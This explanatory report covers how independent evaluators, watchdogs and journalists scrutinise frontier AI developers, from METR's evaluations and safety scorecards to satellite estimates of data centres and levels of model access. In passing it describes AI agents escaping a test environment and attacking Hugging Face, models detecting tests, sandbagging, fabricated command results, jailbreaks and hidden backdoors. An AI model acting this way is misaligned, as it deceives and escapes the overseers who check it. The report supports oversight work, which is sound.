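# How independent technologists and civil society scrutinise frontier AI developers

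## Who scrutinises frontier AI developers from outside, and why is it needed?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outside scrutiny is any examination of such a company's models, conduct or claims by people who are not on its staff or in government. Non-profit and commercial testers, university researchers, watchdog groups, campaigners and journalists all do this work. Most can examine only what a company sells or publishes. A few get more access, on terms the company largely sets.

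### The information gap

Before a developer releases a model, its own staff test it. They give it questions and tasks to look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, add safeguards where they find a problem, and test again. The company then decides whether to release the model. If it does, it usually also publishes a system card, a report that describes the tests and safeguards. The same company therefore chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results and decides how much to publish. It sometimes gives few details of how it reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that companies often omit the methods of outside tests too, and sometimes even the testers' names.

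The gap extends to ordinary facts about the companies. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist tried to learn how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but the companies declined to say. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and counted 373 people, out of more than 11,000 staff at the four companies. A count from public sources is bound to be rough, but when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that it was too low, they again gave no figure of their own.

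The gap matters more when the missing fact is whether a safeguard works. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round them, in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

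*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why developers should not be the only ones checking their models. First, a developer may misrepresent what it knows. Tobacco companies, for example, had data on the harm their products did and concealed it for about fifty years. Second, a developer may miss flaws, because the range of possible model behaviour is vast and a model's inner workings are notoriously hard to understand. The tobacco comparison is an argument about incentives and does not show that any AI company has hidden a bad result. The second reason is harder to dismiss because it applies even to a company acting in good faith.

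Publishing more would close only part of the gap. Some details, such as how a model might assist a chemical or biological attack, could help attackers if a company published them. Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts need to see material that the public cannot.

Governments can do some of this checking, and AISI already does. But governments have their own interests, and in the United States the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, argues for a further layer of oversight that answers only to the public interest. It cites the US Department of Defense, which labelled Anthropic a "supply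 chain risk" after the company resisted certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation.

### Evaluation, audit and watchdog work

Outside scrutiny covers several activities that news reports often treat as one. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one claim through each. Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "Our model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon."

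An evaluation measures something about the model. The evaluator might write questions about the steps at which novices usually fail and have specialists grade the model's answers, or might compare novices who have the model's help with novices who do not. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get the model to show the most it can do. Without elicitation, a low score may only reflect a weak test. A clear success refutes a claim that the model lacks a capability, but repeated failures only make that claim more plausible, and only for the version and conditions tested.

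Those conditions can be restrictive. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates the biology capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before its public release in September 2026. NPR reported that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

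An audit uses non-public information to check a company's claim against a stated standard, such as the company's own safety policy. The auditor of the weapon claim would ask for the records of the company's tests, including any that went badly. She would want to know whether the staff tested the same version that customers later received, what result would have stopped the release, and who approved the release. She might also run new tests, but she would be judging whether the company's practices gave it good grounds for its claim. Brundage and colleagues judged that audits of frontier developers in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

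People have mistaken evaluations for audits since the field began. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and many readers took this for oversight. METR's founder rejected that reading in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (Barnes, 2024), calling the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. Her team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal agreement that those findings would inform the decision to release. The testers could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version that OpenAI released, which had improved in relevant ways.

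A watchdog tracks a developer's conduct and promises, mostly from public sources, and publicises the failures. In response to the weapon claim, it would read the company's documents rather than test the model. It would check whether the company promised an outside test, whether the system card describes one, and whether the threshold for "help" has moved since the last version of the safety policy. For example, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, compared the common belief that METR had regular early access to new models with what the companies were doing. Such work can show that a company broke a promise, but not whether the model would help a novice.

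### Who does the work

Most of the specialist evaluators are small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks on their own. It is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that these agents can complete. Apollo Research examines whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce evaluates AI systems, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Palisade Research studies what AI systems are capable of, and Redwood Research focuses on the risk that people lose control of them. Some of these groups also investigate accidents. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI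 models and datasets, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Commercial evaluators sell similar skills. Vals AI builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure how models perform in particular industries. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, meaning its staff work inside Anthropic for a period.

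Data and forecasting groups rarely test safety claims directly, but others who scrutinise AI developers rely on their work. Epoch AI compiles figures on models, benchmark scores and computing power. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes forecasts of AI development. Academics supply methods, criticise existing ones, and sometimes compare the companies themselves. A Stanford study from late 2025, cited by Mint, suggested that AI firms had become more secretive.

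Watchdogs range from one-person blogs to expert panels that issue report cards. Forkast reported in September 2026 that one such panel gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their controls against large-scale or catastrophic misuse. Campaign groups use such evidence to press for change. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to training more powerful systems, while Fathom, a policy non-profit, promotes laws under which governments would license private bodies to check AI companies. Journalists publish information that companies don't volunteer, and give employees and evaluators a way to reach the public.

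Not all of these groups see one another as allies. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators' work has ended up helping the companies, though its writer shares their worry about human extinction. Evaluators also recruit from the same pool of people as the developers they test, and many of METR's staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide, though this is an informal estimate from someone who wants the field to grow. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026, and that Vals AI had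 grown from eight people to roughly 30 within the year. By Glass.ai's estimate, the four large developers have more than 200 employees for each person at METR. Money is only part of the constraint on METR, which is funded by donations. Its chief executive has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers.

### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop tests for AI models, and that as one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees she expected to be more effective from outside. She started alone, within a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and her project was named ARC Evals. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), published on 17 March 2023, described the project's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The early tests examined whether a model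 could obtain money and computing power, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. In December 2023 the team separated from ARC and became METR. For most of the next three years evaluators attracted little notice outside the industry. That changed in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for permanent outside evaluators inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. Within days, Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) explained to Spanish-speaking readers who METR's staff and donors were and why critics doubted its independence. By the end of that month President Trump and several large developers had endorsed outside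 evaluation in a voluntary accord. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

### The ASPIRE framework

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed six requirements for good scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise. They reasoned largely from successes and failures in other industries, so the framework is a reasoned proposal rather than evidence of what has worked for AI. Their cautionary example is Enron, an American energy company whose auditors lacked independence from management, followed formulaic standards and failed to expose a continuing fraud. Scrutiny of that kind may be worse than none because it can create a false sense of security.

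Access covers both the models and information about their development and use. The framework asks for, among other things, the base model (the model before the developer has trained it to behave as a product), other models in the same family, the other components of the finished system, and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Fine-tuning lets a tester find out what a model could do if somebody trained it to stop refusing requests. Wider access also raises the danger that someone leaks or steals the model, so the framework favours structured access, in which outsiders work with the model remotely through a cloud service.

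A searching attitude is the willingness to look for problems beyond a fixed list of tests. Benchmarks are easy to standardise, but they quickly become outdated and a developer can tune a product to pass them, much as Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Scrutineers should try to "break" a model by provoking bad behaviour and "stretch" it by drawing out its greatest abilities, and they need legal protection to do so. The Volkswagen comparison has become more apt since 2023, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators must now work out how a model that detects it is being observed would behave elsewhere (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

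Proportionality means that the amount of scrutiny should match the risk. A model warrants more scrutiny if it is more capable, has a novel design, will have many users, or is meant for a field such as medicine or policing. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has evaluated them, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators start with a prediction based on earlier models and adjust the level of scrutiny as results come in.

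Scrutiny is independent only if the developer gives up some control over who the scrutineers are and how they are paid, what they examine and how, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. Control over access may matter most, because whoever grants it can effectively veto the whole exercise, even if the scrutineers take no money from the company.

Outside evaluators need resources, meaning time, money and computing power. GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before its release, and the paper recommended at least that much outside scrutiny for the frontier models of 2023, with more as risks grew. In practice, outside evaluators have had much less time. Palisade's head of policy told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio had four days with Astra, though that may be an extreme case.

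No single team can meet the last requirement, expertise. Judging the weapon claim requires people who understand pathogens and weapons programmes as well as people who can get the most out of a language model, and experts on pathogens and weapons are few and hard to hire. The need for expertise also makes independence harder to achieve. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to do the work will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

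Anderljung and colleagues wanted scrutiny to begin during a model's development and continue after its release, when users discover abilities that nobody had tested for. But most outside testing has taken place in the days before a public launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that the launch is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack that month began inside one of OpenAI's own safety tests, before any public release.

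## What can outsiders find out without a company's cooperation?

Outsiders who have no agreement with a frontier developer can still use its released models, read its publications and look at the data centres it builds. They don't need special access to do this, so the company can't stop their work by withdrawing access. But they often have to infer what they most want to know from indirect evidence, and some of those inferences are much more reliable than others.

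### Testing released models

How much a tester can do depends on how the company released the model. Most leading American models are closed, meaning they stay on the company's servers and customers send them text and get text back. A tester with an ordinary account has only this black-box access. She can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and the company's terms of service may forbid the test.

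Outsiders have more freedom with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, inspect its internals or train it further. The developer can't watch these tests or switch the copy off.

METR lists 15 reports on what models can do on their own, and it produced three of them with no company involvement. Those three, all from the first half of 2025, cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of models from DeepSeek and from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR used a copy of R1 that a third party hosted.

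METR began with 76 tasks that a computer could score, in areas such as hacking, AI research and general software engineering. It hired human experts to attempt the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. For 18 tasks that needed expertise they lacked, METR estimated the time instead.

METR then turned R1 into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. At each step the scaffold prompted R1 to write a plan, propose six commands and rate them, and then ran the command with the highest rating. The evaluators improved this set-up on separate practice tasks to avoid tuning the agent to the test. R1 generally had five or more attempts at each task, of up to ten hours each.

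Finally, METR fitted a curve relating R1's chance of success on a task to the time the task took human experts. By this estimate, R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took experts 35 minutes. The figure for V3, an earlier DeepSeek model without R1's training in step-by-step reasoning, was 33 minutes. R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and much worse than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released the following month. METR concluded that the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier on its tasks, and it found no significant evidence that R1 could act autonomously beyond the level of existing models.

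The result was useful partly because it differed from what DeepSeek's own figures suggested. DeepSeek had reported gains of 30 and 38 percentage points for R1 over V3 on two coding benchmarks, but the two models were nearly level on METR's longer tasks. DeepSeek hadn't hidden its weaker results, as its paper also included benchmarks with small gains, but a reader of the headline numbers would have expected R1 to be a much better agent than V3.

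METR's score is best read as a minimum for what R1 could do. The evaluators made only a moderate effort to draw out the model's abilities, and less than a week of that work noticeably improved the agent. R1 sometimes invented the results of commands it had never run. More training might fix this fault, and anyone with the weights could attempt it. METR also did not try to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

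Scores also vary with the tester's set-up. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, the US government's testing centre scored GPT-5.5 at 79% on a reasoning benchmark, while the benchmark's own team got 85%. A gap that large could easily change which of two similar models looks stronger.

Timing is a harder limit. By the time METR published its report on R1, anyone could already download the model, and no one can take back published weights. If METR had found a dangerous ability, it could have warned people about R1 but not prevented the release.

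### Scoring companies from their documents

Testing a model reveals little about the company behind it, such as whether anyone there has the authority to stop a release. Several groups try to judge the companies from the information those companies publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Stanford University, is the narrowest of the main scorecards and measures only disclosure. It scored 13 companies against 100 indicators, each a specific disclosure, such as a company's five main sources of licensed training data. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their practices and gathered the information themselves for six companies. The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group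 averaging 36.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, that scored badly. Individual cases provide better evidence of a real decline. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the project. A high score therefore partly reflects effort put into reporting, although encouraging that effort is one of the project's aims.

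SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates the safety frameworks in which companies set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. It last updated its ratings in July 2026.

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from company documents, research papers, news reports and published benchmark results. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

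A panel of seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. No formula connects the indicators to the grades, so each reviewer can decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

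Anthropic's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, which earned grades of C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. The lowest scores that earn those letters are 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Anthropic's published score is 2.66 because a domain score can fall anywhere between one letter's minimum and the next. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic got a C+. OpenAI, at 2.28, just missed the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage of the institute's report gives it that grade.

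| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
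| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The table gives some support to the worry that a company can earn a good grade by publishing a lot rather than by being safe. The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing cover actions that don't make a company's current models any safer, namely answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

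However, leaving out information sharing would lower the three leaders' scores by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points and keep the top four companies in the same order. The deeper problem is that disclosure affects every domain, because reviewers can give credit only for testing or oversight they know about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It therefore chooses indicators for which public evidence reveals meaningful differences. This makes the comparison more informative, but an F can still reflect either carelessness or secrecy.

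The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far apart the reviewers were. OpenAI was close enough to a boundary that raising about three marks by one step would have given it a C+. The institute accepts that letting reviewers set their own weights makes the grades less consistent, and it gave them all the same absolute standards to limit this. It chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, though one founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

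eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that these grades also do not measure how safely a particular model behaves once people are using it. The current harms domain comes closest because it includes outside benchmark tests of released models, but reviewers treated a good benchmark score as evidence of basic functionality and also gave weight to lawsuits and reported incidents.

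Agreement between scorecards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups share material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. A mistake in one of those sources can affect more than one scorecard.

### Comparing promises with conduct

Watchdogs can avoid some of these problems by checking one promise at a time. They need the exact wording of the promise, an event that should have triggered it, and evidence of what the company did. The wording is usually in a published safety framework, and any evidence is usually in the system card for a new model.

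In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared OpenAI's release of a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex with the promises in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework is OpenAI's policy on risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for any of its releases. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had thereby broken SB 53, a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

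Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this. The company argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

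Outsiders can judge the dispute over the wording for themselves. OpenAI's position is awkward because it published its clarification along with the model, when it could have revised the framework first. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the same documents and said he saw no ambiguity.

The dispute over autonomy is harder to settle from outside. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's claim less plausible but doesn't refute it, since a model can lead a ranking without crossing whatever threshold OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the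 model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, yet OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards. It had no definitive measure of autonomy either, but in that case it did without the safeguards.

No regulator had ruled on the complaint when Nolan reported it, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. But the complaint led OpenAI to defend its reading publicly and admit that an important passage of its safety policy was unclear.

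A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when it needs to. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but under its revised policy it would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Such findings are among the most reliable that outsiders produce, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

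### Measuring data centres

Companies have less control over what the public can see of their buildings. The data centres that train and run frontier models can use as much power as a small city, and they need equipment on that scale. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles figures on the industry, estimates the size of these data centres from satellite images, local permits and company statements, and publishes the results in an open database.

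Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find data centres and estimate how much power their computers can draw. Researchers first learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. If they have only a rough location, they search satellite images for large buildings with cooling equipment outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The researchers then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power they can draw.

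Epoch worked out the cooling capacity of different machines from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most other companies.

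In one of Epoch's examples, an aerial image of a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model converts this into 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which can be used to check the estimate. By the industry's usual conversion, every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 48,160 × 4,396 watts, or about 211.7 MW. This is within 1% of the estimate from the image.

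A site's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total power. Google's ratio of total power to IT power is 1.2, so the Omaha building's IT power must be between about 175 and 210 MW, and its total power between about 210 and 253 MW. At Epoch's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, such a building would cost roughly $7 billion to $8 billion. Epoch estimates the number of AI chips in a building by dividing its IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. It often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

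Omaha is an unusually good match. Epoch calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 200 MW, the true figure could easily be 150 or 270. Its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference values when Epoch compared it with other evidence. But Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the model is probably less accurate at new sites.

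Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch guards against such errors by combining sources where it can. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, it had six estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

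Other researchers can examine most of this reasoning, since Epoch publishes its formulas and assumptions. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* noted that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The main commercial alternative, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

The database also has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share lies between 30% and 79%. Some Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible from above, and smaller sites are easy to miss. Epoch often can't tell who is using a data centre, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies under confidential agreements. Its figures are good evidence of how fast the industry is growing, but much weaker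 evidence of how much computing power a particular developer has.

### Unreleased models, training and internal use

A satellite image can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Company documents help little, because training is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about their training data and computing power, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. A model trained on the test answers may look more capable than it is. Outsiders can avoid this problem by writing new questions, but they can't check the company's published scores this way.

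Outsiders also can't test a model that the company hasn't released, even if its staff already use it widely. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed when outside tests took place relative to its internal use of a model, and OpenAI said the testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute's reviewers nevertheless ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The Hugging Face attack, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, came the following month. The reviewers had warned that companies were neglecting the risks of internal use, but they had no way to see what OpenAI's agents were doing.

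METR's guidance on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems lists what the public would need to know about a developer's internal work: what incidents have occurred, whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour, whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models. The evidence on all four is in internal records, such as logs of what the agents did and how staff responded. Employees occasionally leak some of it, but outsiders can't answer these questions systematically unless companies open those records. METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce and publish the evidence.

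## What do outside evaluators get to see when a company cooperates?

A company that agrees to outside testing can give evaluators access to an unreleased model, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, the model's internal workings, or the company's records and staff. This access determines which of the company's claims they can check. Few evaluators get all of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most still had the same access as ordinary customers at the end of 2025, and only a few got a model early or saw more of it.

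### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what testers miss when they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers must guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). Their results also depend on how they word their questions, and a developer that learns the questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

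Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance of missing that answer in n attempts is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so a tester must ask the question about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each new question needs its own set of attempts.

With slightly deeper access, an evaluator can calculate the chance that a language model will give a particular dangerous answer, without waiting for that answer to appear. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each token it might write next. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can multiply them along the dangerous answer. The result covers only one wording, and a model can usually phrase the same advice in many ways. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models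 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to these probabilities as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's internals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages. Testers can repeat a query as often as they like, they don't need to understand how the model works, and they observe how the system would really behave. The company also takes fewer security risks. These are good reasons to use black-box tests to check whether a product will do something harmful, provided the evaluator has the right version of it.

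A company can offer several versions of a model through the same black-box connection, including the finished product with its safeguards and a "helpful-only" model, which the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. To check a claim that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, an evaluator can use the finished product to see whether an ordinary customer could get help, and the helpful-only model to see what a novice could learn if somebody defeated the safeguards. An evaluator who has only the finished product can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

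A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps evaluators understand why it failed a task. The raw text may show whether the model tried and got stuck, decided to refuse, or deliberately did badly. It may also show that the model suspected a test. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception in tests. But the text is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. For this reason, one of METR's *Updates*, from March 2025, argued for keeping models' reasoning legible and faithful.

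White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and alter the model itself. She can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, apply them and repeat, while a black-box tester would have to guess. She can examine the model's activations, the values it computes while producing an answer, for patterns associated with honesty or lying. She can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If it then gives working instructions for a weapon, it already had the ability, while continued failure gives her better grounds for believing that it doesn't.

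None of this shows whether the company tested its model properly. To judge that, an evaluator needs internal documents and interviews with staff, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions. Full reports of internal tests can show whether the company left out bad results, or reported only the results it got with safeguards switched on. At the lowest level of access, a company may give only a yes-or-no statement. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This kind of statement puts the company on record, but the evaluator still has to take it on trust.

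One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. An evaluator who has the whole training dataset may still fail to find a backdoor without access to the model's internals, and one who has a thousand pages of documents can't use them in a week.

Both sides of the debate have interests at stake. Evaluators gain from wider access, and staff of one evaluator, Apollo Research, helped write the case against black-box audits. Google was lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021 when it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated.

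Researchers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning closer to the white-box end. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities, in a package they call black-box, while Charnock and colleagues call the same access grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from a system card that mentions "grey-box testing" unless it also lists the versions, tools and documents the evaluators had.

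### Protecting the model and the questions

Companies have reasons to limit access besides avoiding criticism. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Details of a safety filter could help someone bypass it, and evaluators who work with several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

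Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise that they call de facto white-box access. The model stays on the company's servers, and they say evaluators can run every analysis that full white-box access allows but can't copy the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* develops the idea into a design that combines hardware that keeps the computation confidential, a standard interface through which evaluators get measurements of the model's internals, and a checkpoint that limits how much information leaves. The design is a proposal, and it comes without confirmation from any frontier developer that it protects the developer's trade secrets.

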